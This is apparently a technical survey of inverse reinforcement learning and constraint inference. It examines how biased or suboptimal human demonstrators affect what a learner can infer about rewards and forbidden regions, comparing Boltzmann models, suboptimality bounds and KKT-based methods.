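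In an example from Evans and colleagues, Alice sets out for a vegetarian cafe by the shortest route, which passes a donut store. From a distance she prefers the cafe, but at the store's door the donuts are closer and she goes in. They call her naive because she doesn't foresee this. Beth has similar preferences but is sophisticated, meaning she predicts her own weakness, so she takes a longer route that avoids the store.

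The learner then received data on three trips by one person, two ending at the donut store and one at the cafe by Beth's longer route. It gave a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the cafe. A model without changing preferences infers a preference for donuts and has to treat the cafe trip as noise. Of 50 people who judged the same trips, 54% thought the person preferred the cafe. The margin of error was 7 points, so this result is compatible with an even split, and the judges had no way of knowing the right answer. The experiment shows that people also find the learner's reading plausible.

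Beth's detour has other explanations. She might have been heading for a noodle shop without knowing that it was closed. When Evans and colleagues asked people to explain the detour without telling them what Beth knew, they cited false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation. In constraint learning, another possible explanation is that the street past the donut store is off limits to her.

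### What a biased demonstrator can reveal

Chan and colleagues found that a biased person can often be easier to learn from than a perfectly rational one. They generated 20 small random environments, each with 64 candidate rewards, and simulated people with biases of varying strength. The learner knew the exact bias. For every kind of bias except loss aversion, 30 steps of biased behavior revealed more about the reward than 30 steps of perfectly rational behavior, at least at some strengths of the bias.

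A rational person may do the same thing under many different rewards. In one grid, a rational person always detours around a hole to reach the larger of two rewards, so we can't tell from their path whether the smaller one is worth anything. We can tell from the path of someone who plans only five steps ahead, because they go for the smaller reward if it has any value and otherwise don't.

The same thing happened in a driving simulation with four candidate rewards. When the simulated driver planned seven steps ahead, all four rewards led to similar driving, so the learner learned almost nothing about which one was correct. The rewards produced two distinct kinds of driving when the driver planned only three steps ahead, and the learner's uncertainty dropped to about that of a choice between two equally likely rewards.

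A similar advantage exists for constraints, since the shopper's myopia is what made walking past the nearby kiosk such strong evidence of a ban.

This benefit depends on knowing the bias, at least approximately. When Chan and colleagues' learner treated the biased people as Boltzmann-rational with β = 10, its conclusions could be worse than its initial beliefs. In many cases, a learner that assumed the right kind of bias with the wrong strength still did better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. A learner that confused a low discount factor with a short planning horizon also did better.

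These results support using approximate bias models, but all the demonstrators were simulated, and a short list of possible reward functions is unlikely to include the large cancelling rewards that make small errors in the discount factor so harmful. Choosing the right kind of bias to model is also easier in a simulation than when watching a stranger.

### Learning what people believe

A learner can estimate a bias from tasks where people's rewards are known, instead of choosing one from a list. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) does this for false beliefs about what actions do. The method assumes that people choose well given their beliefs. It searches for the transition probabilities that make the recorded actions most likely under a Boltzmann model with the known rewards, and then uses those probabilities to interpret behavior on new tasks.

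A single known task isn't enough to identify what a person believes their actions will do. If the person always heads for the same target, the method can explain any action by assuming that they expect it to lead straight there. Recording several tasks with different targets rules this out, because the same beliefs must explain all of them. Another safeguard is to consider only beliefs in which each action leads to a place that some action could really reach.

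Twelve people played Lunar Lander, the spacecraft game described earlier, with nine possible landing sites. They crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity. The method inferred that they played as if the game ran more slowly than it did. Reddy and colleagues then built an assistant that worked out where each player expected a command to take the craft and chose the command that would actually take it there. With this help, players landed significantly more often and crashed less. On a seven-point scale, their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

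That is good evidence that the inferred beliefs were useful, but not that the players held them. Reddy and colleagues point out that people may know how something works but lack the mental capacity to plan with that knowledge. In a fast game, even a player who understood it perfectly could make the same mistakes.

To infer constraints with this method, the learner needs recordings in which it already knows the constraints, as it does when fitting β. Otherwise, when people avoid a courtyard that is off limits, the learner could assume they think it is a dead end.

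### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that a learner can't make up for a lack of known tasks by looking for the simplest combination of reward and bias that explains the behavior. They call the demonstrator model a planner. Even if the learner knows the demonstrator's whole policy, any reward fits it, because for any reward there is a planner that produces that policy.

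They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward. Take the commuter who always walks by the canal. Three absurd explanations fit her behavior perfectly:

- She wants nothing, and her planner produces the canal walk regardless of the reward.
- She gets one point for each action she in fact takes, and her planner always picks the action with the most immediate reward.
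- She loses one point for each action she takes, and her planner always picks the action with the least immediate reward.

Each of the absurd explanations can be written as a program that contains a description of the demonstrator's behavior plus a few extra lines. No correct explanation can be much shorter than that description, because running its planner on its reward reproduces the behavior. The absurd explanations are therefore about as short as any correct explanation can be.

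A reasonable explanation probably has to be longer, because it would have to separate the demonstrator's mistakes from her wishes, which takes information that her behavior doesn't contain. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number changes what people will pay, and ask why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The claim about length is a conjecture supported by examples. The argument also assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which the true explanation is very short.

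Another of their results doesn't depend on that conjecture. If we reverse the sign of every reward and have the planner minimize instead of maximize, the behavior is exactly the same, and the description is longer by only two minus signs. We therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from its opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about the reward or the planner that it can't learn from observation. They argue that people must share some of these assumptions because people often agree about when someone else is being irrational.

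### Free but biased, or unbiased but constrained

Constraint inference already makes one assumption about the demonstrator by fixing the nominal reward. This rules out the reversed reward and a reward for doing whatever the demonstrator does, but some planner can still produce the observed behavior from that nominal reward without any constraint.

In the room with the patch, crossing the patch might be allowed but never occur to anyone. Walkers who choose between the aisles by the Boltzmann formula would then split between them exactly as unbiased walkers would if the patch were off limits. Every possible set of recordings therefore has the same probability under both explanations, so more walks can't change the odds between them.

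Suppose a learner starts with these probabilities:

| Explanation | Before any walks | After many walks around the patch |
|---|---|---|
| The patch is allowed and the walkers are unbiased | 60% | almost 0% |
| The patch is allowed but the walkers overlook it | 30% | 75% |
| The patch is off limits and the walkers are unbiased | 10% | 25% |

The probability of a ban rises from 10% to 25% and stays there. A learner that left out the biased walkers, but kept the other two explanations in the same proportion, would be 99.99% sure of a ban after ten walks. A more accurate set of demonstrator models thus keeps the learner from becoming falsely certain, but its final answer depends on how common it assumed the biased walkers' habits to be.

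Preferring the simpler explanation helps little in this example, because both explanations have to name the patch. It can help more when one bias can explain behavior that would otherwise require many bans. If a shopper avoids ten distant markets, one low discount factor may explain all ten, while an explanation based on bans has to list ten forbidden roads.

*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) reports a similar ambiguity in how people use AI systems. A biased user in one environment can behave exactly like an unbiased user in a rescaled one, so the paper uses intervention instead of passive observation.

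### Learning the bias from several tasks

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to get around the impossibility result with modest assumptions. They supposed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, and that the learner either knows the rewards for some of those tasks or can assume the person is close to optimal.

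Their learner represented the planner as a neural network. When some rewards were known, it fitted the network to 7,000 tasks with known rewards and then inferred the rewards of 1,000 more. When no rewards were known, it began with a network trained to plan optimally, then adjusted the network and its estimates of the rewards together. The tasks were 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarded squares. The simulated demonstrators were optimal, myopic, overconfident, underconfident or one of two kinds of hyperbolic discounter, and each also had a noisy version.

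Each method's score is the percentage of the maximum reward that an agent could earn by planning with the inferred rewards. Across all twelve demonstrators, the learner averaged 89.5% with known rewards and about 85% without them. Networks trained to imitate a Boltzmann-rational planner scored 80%, and those trained to imitate an optimal planner scored 67%.

However, a neural network only approximates planning. For an optimal demonstrator, exact planning scored 98.1% and the learned planners about 87%. Exact planning also did better for every biased demonstrator without noise, even though it didn't model the bias. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues concluded that the harm from approximation outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. Their full results are more mixed, because exact planning scored only 9% for the optimal demonstrator with noise and averaged 72% across all twelve demonstrators.

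The learner needed the assumption of near-optimality, and its score fell to around zero without the optimal starting point. Yet one of these failed versions predicted 72% of an optimal demonstrator's moves in new grids, more than any other method in the comparison. As Armstrong and Mindermann described, a wrong reward and a wrong planner can fit each other and predict behavior well.

The experiment also used thousands of demonstrations from demonstrators who planned identically every time. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues acknowledge that real people probably have different biases in different tasks. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposed learning to infer rewards directly from behavior, without modelling the planner. This avoids specifying a bias, but it requires training tasks with known or labelled rewards.

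### Preferences that change with time

Even a correct bias model can leave the reward ambiguous. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) studies this for hyperbolic discounting, which many behavioral scientists think describes people better than exponential discounting.

In one example, a person can go home or buy a gym membership, which gives a reward of −1. After buying it, they can go home or exercise, which gives a reward of −16 immediately and 30 one step later. A reward t steps away has weight 1/(1 + t). At the start, buying the membership and then exercising is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1, which is better than going home. Once the person is at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, which is worse than going home.

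A resolute person sticks to the plan and exercises. A naive person buys the membership but then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees that they would go home too, so they never buy it. Under exponential discounting, all three would behave alike.

Suppose someone never buys a gym membership, and a learner with β = 1 is inferring whether the gym is closed to them. If the learner assumes exponential discounting at 0.9, each refusal provides 8.9 nats of evidence that it is. If it assumes a naive hyperbolic discounter, each provides 1.3 nats, and with a sophisticated one only 0.3. The learner's model therefore has to capture both hyperbolic discounting and whether people foresee their own changes of mind.

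For rewards, Skalse and Abate prove that the behavior of naive and sophisticated people determines the reward only up to a new form of potential shaping, in which reward added at one step is offset later. The size of the offset now depends on the discounting and the environment, and no simple formula gives it. With exponential discounting, the Bellman update can compute a state's value from the states one step ahead, but this is generally impossible when discounting is not exponential.

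They also consider a machine that uses the inferred reward but discounts differently from the person. They show that in almost any environment that ends after a limited number of steps, for every reward there is another that explains the person's behavior equally well but leads the machine to a different policy, provided the two discount functions weigh the next step differently. So a learner could model the gym-avoider perfectly and still not know what that person would do if they were consistent.

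### Models fitted to real people

Recent work has begun to fit richer models to human data. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings of 52 people crossing simulated roads and 47 driving on a simulated highway. Its method learns one reward together with several planners that look different distances ahead, then estimates how much weight each planner gets in each situation.

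On episodes withheld from training, the method's top prediction matched 64.7% of the pedestrians' actions, compared with 54.9% for a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight. For drivers, the figures were 71.8% and 62.9%. Direct imitation, which doesn't infer a reward, did better than both methods, at 68.9% for pedestrians and 79.4% for drivers.

The new demonstrator model changed the predictions more clearly than it changed the inferred rewards. The rewards from the two methods had an average correlation of about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers, similar to the correlation between repeated runs of the same method. Nobody knows the true rewards, so it is unclear which method came closer to them. Better predictions are useful for constraint inference because p is itself a prediction, but Kim and colleagues tested predictions in situations like those in the training data, whereas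 p concerns places that nobody entered.

A model of the demonstrator can also include limits on human attention. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) simulated drivers who plan with a simplified picture of the road. In one scene, a driver with a moderate tendency to ignore ice crosses one icy patch but avoids another, while a driver with a stronger tendency crosses both and risks sliding into parked cars.

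Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers and tried to infer each driver's biases from 125 trajectories. They could estimate a tendency to ignore traffic cones more accurately than a tendency to ignore parked cars. Because hitting a parked car is so serious, drivers usually noticed parked cars despite the bias. The most dangerous biases may therefore be among the hardest to detect. The researchers also applied the method to recorded traffic scenes, but the drivers were still simulated.

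*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) takes a less detailed approach for AI systems trained on human feedback. It adjusts the assumed rationality for each response, which lets the learner discount an answer that seems biased without discounting everything people say about the same scenario.

A short literature search found no constraint-inference method that explicitly models the demonstrator's biases. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) chooses new starting points and goals to make demonstrations more informative, but it still relies on the conditions for an optimal trajectory. The 2026 method of Shah, Lisowska and colleagues allows for people wanting different things, but not for their planning badly. The search also found no test of McPherson and colleagues' suggestion about attitudes to risk.

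## The case for replacing the noise model with a bound on suboptimality

A suboptimality bound is a declared limit on how much worse than the best a demonstration may be. It replaces the probabilities in the demonstrator model. The learner doesn't have to model why or how often people fall short, and assumes only that they never fall short by more than the bound. For example, a user may not know whether the commuter takes the canal out of habit, ignorance or preference, but still be confident that her walk is no more than one and a half times as long as it has to be.

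### Cheaper trajectories as evidence

The reasoning is simplest for perfect demonstrators, whose suboptimality bound is zero. In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) consider robots with a known cost (a reward with its sign reversed), such as path length. If a demonstration is the lowest-cost trajectory that respects every constraint, any lower-cost trajectory between the same start and goal must break a constraint. If it breaks no constraint the learner knows, it must break an unknown one.

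Their algorithm has three steps:

1. For each demonstration, sample cheaper trajectories that obey the known constraints, such as the robot's physical limits.
2. Divide the space into cells and look for a way to mark each cell safe or unsafe. Every cell on a demonstration must be safe, and every cheaper trajectory must contain at least one unsafe cell.
3. Mark each undecided cell safe in turn and try to complete the rest of the map. If no map works, that cell is certainly unsafe.

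With this procedure, the learner infers the same thing from ten identical walks as from one. Under the Boltzmann model, each morning walk along the canal added 1.09 nats of evidence for a ban on the courtyard.

Chou and colleagues use a five-by-five grid with a U-shaped forbidden area to show how much the lower-cost trajectories add to what demonstrations reveal. Before any demonstrations, there are 2²⁵ possible forbidden areas, or about 34 million. Four demonstrations show that the cells they visit are safe, which leaves 256 possibilities, including that nothing is forbidden. Requiring every lower-cost trajectory to contain an unsafe cell leaves only 3. These differ only in two cells, at least one of which must be unsafe. No further demonstration can distinguish them, because every lower-cost trajectory that passes through one of the two cells also passes through the other or through a cell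 already known to be unsafe.

The method can establish only the outer edge of a forbidden area. To be certain that a cell is unsafe, the learner must know that all the other cells on some lower-cost trajectory are safe, so the unsafe cell must be next to a safe one. The cost function limits what the learner can find even along the edge. For example, when cost is path length, no shortcut passes through just one cell in the middle of a long straight wall, so the learner can't be certain about any particular cell there.

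### Allowing for mistakes

Suppose a demonstration can cost up to 1 + δ times as much as the best permitted trajectory. If the demonstration costs c, the best permitted trajectory costs at least c/(1 + δ), so any trajectory with a cost below that bound must be unsafe. A trajectory that costs between c/(1 + δ) and c may be a permitted one that the demonstrator missed.

In the room with the patch, the straight route is 10 metres long and the left aisle is 11. Suppose the patch is open, but a walker takes the left aisle out of habit. At δ = 0, the learner infers that every route shorter than 11 metres is blocked, so it wrongly forbids the patch. At δ = 0.2, the cutoff drops to 11/1.2, or 9.17 metres. No route is that short, so the learner no longer infers the false constraint.

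The bound also makes the learner miss real constraints. If the patch were covered in wet paint, the recording would be the same, and at δ = 0.2 the learner would infer nothing from it. In general, the learner can establish a ban only if the ban makes the demonstrator's trajectory longer than the forbidden one by more than a fraction δ. If people had to leave the room and use a 15-metre corridor, the cutoff would be 12.5 metres, and the learner would still be certain that something blocked all three routes through the room.

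Even if a thousand people took the 11-metre route, the learner would still infer nothing about the patch. That is the right response if they all learned the route from one another, but it discards overwhelming evidence if they chose independently.

Chou and colleagues recognize that little may be learned when δ is large, and offer an alternative that gives each trajectory between the two limits a probability of being unsafe. They used it on recordings of people steering a simulated car around a box and between trees. For a demonstration of cost c, they treated trajectories with a cost below 0.9c as certainly unsafe, which corresponds to a δ of about 0.11. As the cost rose from 0.9c to c, the probability fell linearly from 1 to 0. A similar rule with δ = 0.2 would give the 10-metre route across the patch a 55% chance of being forbidden.

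The inferred map had a larger error in the driving test than in any of their other experiments. They had expected this, because the rule can mislabel trajectories when people drive imperfectly. Their guarantee for this test is very weak, since it allows false constraints as far from the box as the car could travel in 19 seconds. The sliding probability is also an assumption about how errors are distributed, and the bound was supposed to make such assumptions unnecessary.

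### Finding the forbidden part of a trajectory

A learner that is sure a trajectory breaks a rule still has to work out where in the trajectory this happens. *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (Peng and Billard, 2024) treats this as positive-unlabeled learning, in which a program learns to separate two classes from examples of one class and an unlabelled mixture of both. The demonstrated states are the examples of what is allowed, and the mixture comes from a simulated agent that pursues the reward under the constraints inferred so far.

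In each round, the method keeps the agent's trajectories whose reward, multiplied by 1 − δ, is at least that of the demonstration from the same starting point. It marks as forbidden any state on those trajectories that is farther than a chosen distance from every demonstrated state. It then retrains a neural network on the forbidden and demonstrated states. Users set δ according to their confidence in the demonstrators. Peng and Billard set it to 0 for a robot arm moving in two dimensions and 0.03 for one moving in three.

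The printed formula works only for positive rewards. In the arm tasks, the reward is minus the distance travelled, so multiplying it by 0.97 makes it larger. The filter would accept trajectories up to 3% longer than the demonstration, when it should accept only shorter ones. A bound on a positive cost avoids this problem.

The distance threshold matters at least as much as δ. At a threshold of zero, the method forbids nearly everything that the agent visits and the demonstrators don't. Peng and Billard admit that choosing the threshold can be tricky. For a simulated cheetah, they set it by guessing that about 80% of the states visited by an unconstrained agent were forbidden. So although the method assumes less about the demonstrators, it assumes more about the size of the forbidden region.

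On a task with hidden speed limits, a policy trained on constraints inferred with the suboptimality bound broke the true constraints in 3.5% of steps, compared with 28.1% for the maximum-entropy method from the 2021 paper *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. In the three-dimensional arm task, the method using the bound found 94% of the forbidden region, but only 48% of what it marked as forbidden really was. Its low rate of violations there may partly reflect excessive caution.

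The demonstrators in the arm tasks were simulated agents trained with an entropy bonus, which made them behave much as the Boltzmann model predicts. The maximum-entropy method did worse even though its model of the demonstrators was roughly right, so the difference probably comes from how the two methods train their networks. The comparison provides little evidence about how the methods would perform when demonstrators have strong habits or plan only a short way ahead.

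### Conditions for local optimality

A string pulled tight around a peg bends only where the peg presses on it. A trajectory that nobody can improve by a small permitted change behaves in a similar way. If it bends where the known cost and physics give no reason to, something unknown must be pressing on it. The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions express this idea in equations:

∇c + λ∇g + ν∇h = 0, with λ ≥ 0 and λg = 0.

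Here c is the cost, the unknown constraint requires g ≤ 0, and the laws of motion require h = 0. The gradient ∇ gives the direction and steepness of change when the trajectory shifts slightly. The multipliers λ and ν measure how strongly the constraint and the laws of motion affect the trajectory, and λg = 0 means that a constraint has an effect only where the trajectory reaches its boundary, g = 0.

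*Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) searches for all constraints of a given form, such as boxes, under which the demonstrations satisfy these conditions. It counts a place as certainly unsafe only if every such constraint forbids it. When the demonstrations are exactly locally optimal and the true constraint has the given form, the true constraint is always one of the candidates, so the method never marks a safe place as certainly unsafe.

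For someone like the commuter, local optimality is a weaker assumption than being within δ of the best, because no small change turns her canal walk into the courtyard route. But the learner can infer less from it. In one example from Chou and colleagues, two paths bend around a box. If both paths are the shortest possible, the learner can be sure that part of the box is forbidden. If they are only locally optimal, a line of no thickness would explain them equally well, so the learner can't be sure that any area is forbidden.

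The guarantee doesn't extend to imperfect demonstrations, because no general rule links a trajectory's extra cost to how badly it violates the KKT conditions. Even a user who knows that people's trajectories cost at most 10% more than the optimal ones can't convert that bound into a tolerance for the KKT conditions. The method instead looks for the constraint that minimizes the total violation. When people demonstrated a robot bartender's movements imperfectly in virtual reality, the areas the method marked as certain still tended to lie inside the true ones.

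The method can also allow for uncertainty about the cost. How much it learns depends more on which behaviors the possible costs could explain than on how many weights are unknown. The learner inferred nothing when two weights were unknown and could be negative, because the demonstrator might have been trying to make the path long. It recovered the box exactly when twenty weights were unknown but all had to be positive.

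Counterfactual KKT, introduced by Zhang and colleagues in October 2026, combines the KKT conditions with examples of forbidden behavior. It is meant for robots whose dynamics are unknown, so a neural network first learns from the demonstrations how the robot moves. The method then takes stretches of 24 steps, adds random changes to the controls, and simulates the results. It treats a variation as forbidden if its reward plus estimated future reward exceeds the demonstrator's.

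Zhang and colleagues prove that such a variation must break a constraint if the demonstrator is globally optimal and both the simulation and the estimate are exact. Otherwise, following the variation and then continuing in the best permitted way would outperform the demonstrator, which global optimality rules out. Local optimality isn't enough for this proof, although the method is intended for locally optimal demonstrations. Because this part of the method treats any improvement as a violation, it in effect assumes δ = 0.

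The researchers don't expect these conditions to hold exactly, so they checked the variations against the true constraints in five simulated robot tasks. In every task, at least 92% of the selected variations broke a constraint. But these demonstrators were trained to maximize the reward. A demonstrator with bad habits would miss many more permitted improvements, which the method could mistake for violations.

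Both halves of the method are necessary. The network ruled out every transition in the test data for all five tasks when trained on the variations alone, and it was too permissive in four of the five when trained with the KKT conditions alone. With both, it came much closer to the true share of permitted transitions, and robots trained with the combined method violated the constraints 35% to 97% less often than robots trained with the leading earlier method for learning from fixed datasets.

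For constraints of a known form, Zhang and colleagues also analyze what happens when the learned dynamics are slightly wrong:

change in the inferred constraint ≤ K × change in the dynamics model + smaller terms,

where the dynamics model is represented by the weights of its neural network. The result requires smooth equations with a well-determined solution, and a clear distinction between constraints that press on the trajectory and constraints that don't. It holds only near the model in question, and K can be very large if the data barely determine the constraint. It also covers errors about the robot, not errors about the demonstrator.

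An experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests that wrong assumptions about the demonstrator can cause serious errors. The method used one trajectory from each of two simulated robots to infer how far back that robot was allowed to go. The true limit was −3 for both. It inferred −2.98 for a cheetah but −2.05 for an ant-like robot, which wrongly forbids almost one unit of permitted ground. The ant's demonstrations fitted the KKT conditions less well, which they link to the larger error.

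### Combining several imperfect demonstrators

A single bound has to cover the worst demonstrator. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, instead give each demonstrator a separate bound, though they infer rewards rather than constraints. For any candidate reward, they define a demonstrator's shortfall as the difference between the best achievable average reward and the average reward that demonstrator earns. The learner keeps all the candidates under which every demonstrator k's shortfall is at most ε_k. Each candidate's values can't be negative and must sum to 1, which fixes the units of ε_k.

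Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set of remaining rewards, and it shrinks the set exactly when the demonstrator's shortfall under at least one of those rewards exceeds the new bound. Kim and colleagues measure the error in the result as the largest shortfall of the truly optimal behavior under any remaining reward. They prove two limits on this error, both assuming that the declared bounds don't exclude any of the true rewards.

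One limit applies when the demonstrators, or some weighted mixture of them, behave almost optimally. The error is then at most

(distance of the mixture from optimal behavior) + (weighted average of the bounds),

where the distance adds up the differences in how often each action occurs in each state.

In the other limit, demonstrators can be far from optimal, but for every reward with an error above some tolerance, at least one of them must expose it. Under some correct reward, that demonstrator's shortfall from optimal behavior must be within the tolerance of the declared bound. Under the wrong reward, the shortfall must be large enough to exceed the bound, so the learner discards that reward. People who each know a different shortcut can together reveal a reward that none of them pursues well. But the bounds must be nearly exact, because a demonstrator who does much better than declared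 exposes very little.

Kim and colleagues also prove that maximum-entropy estimation can keep a large error on data for which their own method's error limit is arbitrarily small, even with a separate β for each demonstrator. Their proof uses a single choice between two options. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose one careful person picks the better option, A, 95% of the time and has a suboptimality bound of 0.05. Another 25 people always pick B and have a bound of 1, which excludes nothing. If the learner assigns β = 10 to the careful person and β = 1 to the others, the most likely reward favors B by slightly more than 0.5, out of a possible 1. A learner that uses the bounds can be wrong by at most 0.053, because if B were better by more than that, the careful person would exceed their bound.

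The proof sets every β in advance, based on the declared bounds, and requires each to be positive. A bound of 1 means that the user knows nothing about how well someone chooses. Setting β = 0 would express the same ignorance and remove the 25 careless people from the calculation. The example therefore shows the danger of crediting poor demonstrators with even a little rationality, but it doesn't rule out a maximum-entropy method with better values of β.

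In the main experiment, simulated demonstrators crossed a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, some of which were shortcuts. A demonstrator who didn't know about a portal behaved as if it weren't there. The table gives the average error over 20 random maps.

| What demonstrator number k knows | Method | Error with 1 demonstrator | Error with 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first k portals | Bounds | 0.428 | 0.002 |
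| The first k portals | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Only portal k | Bounds | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Only portal k | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The last two rows are the most interesting because no demonstrator in them becomes good at the task. The maximum-entropy learner hardly improves, because it fits one reward to the pooled behavior of people who mostly miss the shortcuts. However, it used β = 1 for everyone, and fitting β might have helped. Some of the other learner's advantage may come from its extra rule for choosing among the remaining rewards, which picks the one that best separates the demonstrators from a much worse policy.

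Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern with a small language model that learned to score answers to arithmetic problems. Each of five simulated demonstrators could use only one of five tools, such as addition, and made a dummy call whenever it needed another. With bounds on suboptimality, the model scored a correct answer above a nearly correct one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% of the time with all five. With the maximum-entropy method, it did so 32% of the time on average, which is worse than guessing.

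### Where the bound comes from

All these guarantees require someone to supply the bound. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it may be unknown, and suggest starting with a loose bound and tightening it while monitoring performance on separate validation data. This tuning is harder for constraints when all the data are positive, because false constraints can improve the fit. For example, the learner that wrongly marked two of the commuter's routes as closed predicted her walks perfectly.

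One could estimate δ more directly by recording people where the constraints are known and measuring how far they exceed the lowest possible cost, much as one can fit β to walks recorded without the obstacle. The estimate is useful only if people are no more wasteful on the new task. Comparing demonstrations of the same task also provides a partial check. If one walker covers 11 metres and another covers 12, and both obey the rules, the best permitted route is at most 11 metres and δ must be at least 0.09. This check can show that δ is too small but not that it is large enough. The commuter walks for exactly six minutes every day, so comparing her recordings would not reveal that δ is too small.

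If the bound is too small, the learner again infers false constraints, this time with certainty. The commuter's six-minute walk is 50% longer than the four-minute route through the courtyard. At δ = 0.2, the learner concludes that any route shorter than five minutes is forbidden. It therefore doesn't rule out the high street, but after a single morning it is certain that the courtyard is forbidden. The Boltzmann learner would have raised the odds of a ban only threefold by then. Seeing the commuter in the courtyard would correct either learner. Chou and colleagues' 2018 algorithm drops an inferred violation when a later demonstration contradicts it.

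Some biases are so severe that a bound large enough to allow them leaves the learner little to infer. By the learner's values, the short-sighted shopper gives up a market worth 5.99 for a kiosk worth 0.95, a loss of 84%. With a bound that allows this, the learner could infer a ban only when the option people avoid is worth more than six times what they choose. A bound therefore works better for people who are slightly wasteful for unknown reasons than for people with one severe, well-understood bias.

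A percentage bound also depends on what the user counts as part of the task. If the commuter's trip includes a 20-minute train ride, her total is 26 minutes instead of a possible 24, and a δ of 0.09 is enough to cover her habit, even though her walk has not changed. Stating the bound in minutes would avoid this problem, but the user would then have to decide whether the same allowance suits short and long trips.

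Defenders of the approach can reply that a learner with a generous bound at least identifies the places it can't classify. Chou and colleagues' 2020 method sorts places into safe, unsafe and undecided, and a cautious robot can plan routes through only the safe ones. A large bound then makes the robot less efficient but no less safe. In the room, such a robot would keep to the aisles that people had used and stay off the patch, even if the patch had been open.

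## Whether the results about rewards hold for constraints

A constraint learner assumes that people's reward is known and infers where they are not allowed to go, so theorems about wrongly inferred rewards may not apply to it. Skalse and Abate proved their negative results only for rewards, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* leaves environments with constraints to future work. The evidence about constraints consists of a few theorems that assume optimal or nearly optimal demonstrators, some simulations, and arguments from the structure of reward inference and constraint inference.

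### A wrong β

A wrong β is provably harmless for inferring rewards, because it never changes how the inferred reward ranks policies. Suppose the commuters' β is 1 and all three of their routes are open. A reward learner that assumes β = 3 infers that they mind each minute of walking a third as much as they do, but its predictions still match their behavior exactly.

A constraint learner can't make this correction because the user has fixed the penalty for each minute of travel. It can only forbid routes, which sets their probabilities to zero and scales up the others by a common factor. Whatever it forbids, a model with β = 3 predicts that the shorter of two permitted routes a minute apart is 20 times as popular as the longer one, while the real ratio is 2.7. As the earlier examples showed, this error can make the learner infer false bans and miss real ones, so the theorem doesn't hold for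 constraints.

One advantage of the fixed reward is that a user with enough recordings can see that the model is wrong, because no set of bans can produce a ratio of 2.7. A user who learns rewards can't detect the error this way, since the Boltzmann model can fit any policy that gives every action some chance. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm computes the remaining mismatch, but uses it only to decide whether another ban would reduce it enough.

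### What a single visit can correct

Skalse and Abate give their reward learner the demonstrator's whole policy, and a wrong discount factor still ruins the inference. With the same information, a learner of hard constraints would do much better, because it relies on where people ever go and not, as a reward learner does, on how often they go there. If people have some chance, however small, of taking each permitted step, they eventually go everywhere they can reach without breaking a rule. A learner that forbids only what they never do would then make no harmful mistake, whatever the demonstrators' β, discount factor or beliefs.

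The short-sighted shopper takes the open road to the market on 6% of trips, so a false ban on that road lasts about 16 trips on average. But a reward learner with the wrong discount factor would keep misjudging the market no matter how many trips it observed.

This protection can be useless in practice. If the shopper's β were 50 instead of 5, the shopper would go to the market on only about one in 500 billion trips. The commuter with the canal habit never enters the courtyard.

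It also works only for hard constraints. Gaurav and colleagues prefer soft constraints partly because they allow for sensor noise and occasional violations in the recordings, but this tolerance also makes false constraints harder to rule out. Suppose couriers save two minutes by crossing the loading bay, no rule limits crossing, and they remember the shortcut on only 30% of trips. A learner that assumes the couriers act optimally can conclude that a rule allows crossing on at most 30% of trips. Each crossing is consistent with that rule, and a thousand more trips would only make the 30% estimate more precise.

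Some methods that aim at hard constraints also lose the protection. Malik, Anwar and colleagues introduced a neural-network method in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that gives each state-action pair a feasibility between 0 and 1. As Liu and colleagues describe it, the model multiplies a trajectory's weight by the feasibilities along it, raised to a chosen power. With a power of 1, a single feasibility of 0.024 can reduce an expected visit rate of 30% to an observed rate of 1%. Because that feasibility is above zero, the network has in effect learned a penalty instead of a ban, and a visit doesn't refute the constraint.

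### Constraints that make people look optimal

Gaurav and colleagues did not test their hypothesis that, given suboptimal demonstrations, their method would learn constraints under which those demonstrations are optimal. But one can follow their procedure for the commuter:

1. With no constraints, the best route is the courtyard. She never takes it, so the learner raises its cost above the limit.
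2. The best remaining route is the high street. She never takes that either, so its cost goes up too.
3. The best remaining route is the canal, which matches the recordings, and the procedure stops.

Gaurav and colleagues prove that an idealized version of this loop ends with a policy that reproduces the demonstrator's trajectories, if only one policy fits. Their practical algorithm simplifies a difficult optimization step and loses this guarantee, but it still converged in their experiments. On slippery grids, a little noise in the demonstrations improved the inferred constraint, and too much made it worse. The slippery floor caused that noise, so the experiment doesn't show how a systematic habit of the demonstrator would affect the inferred constraint.

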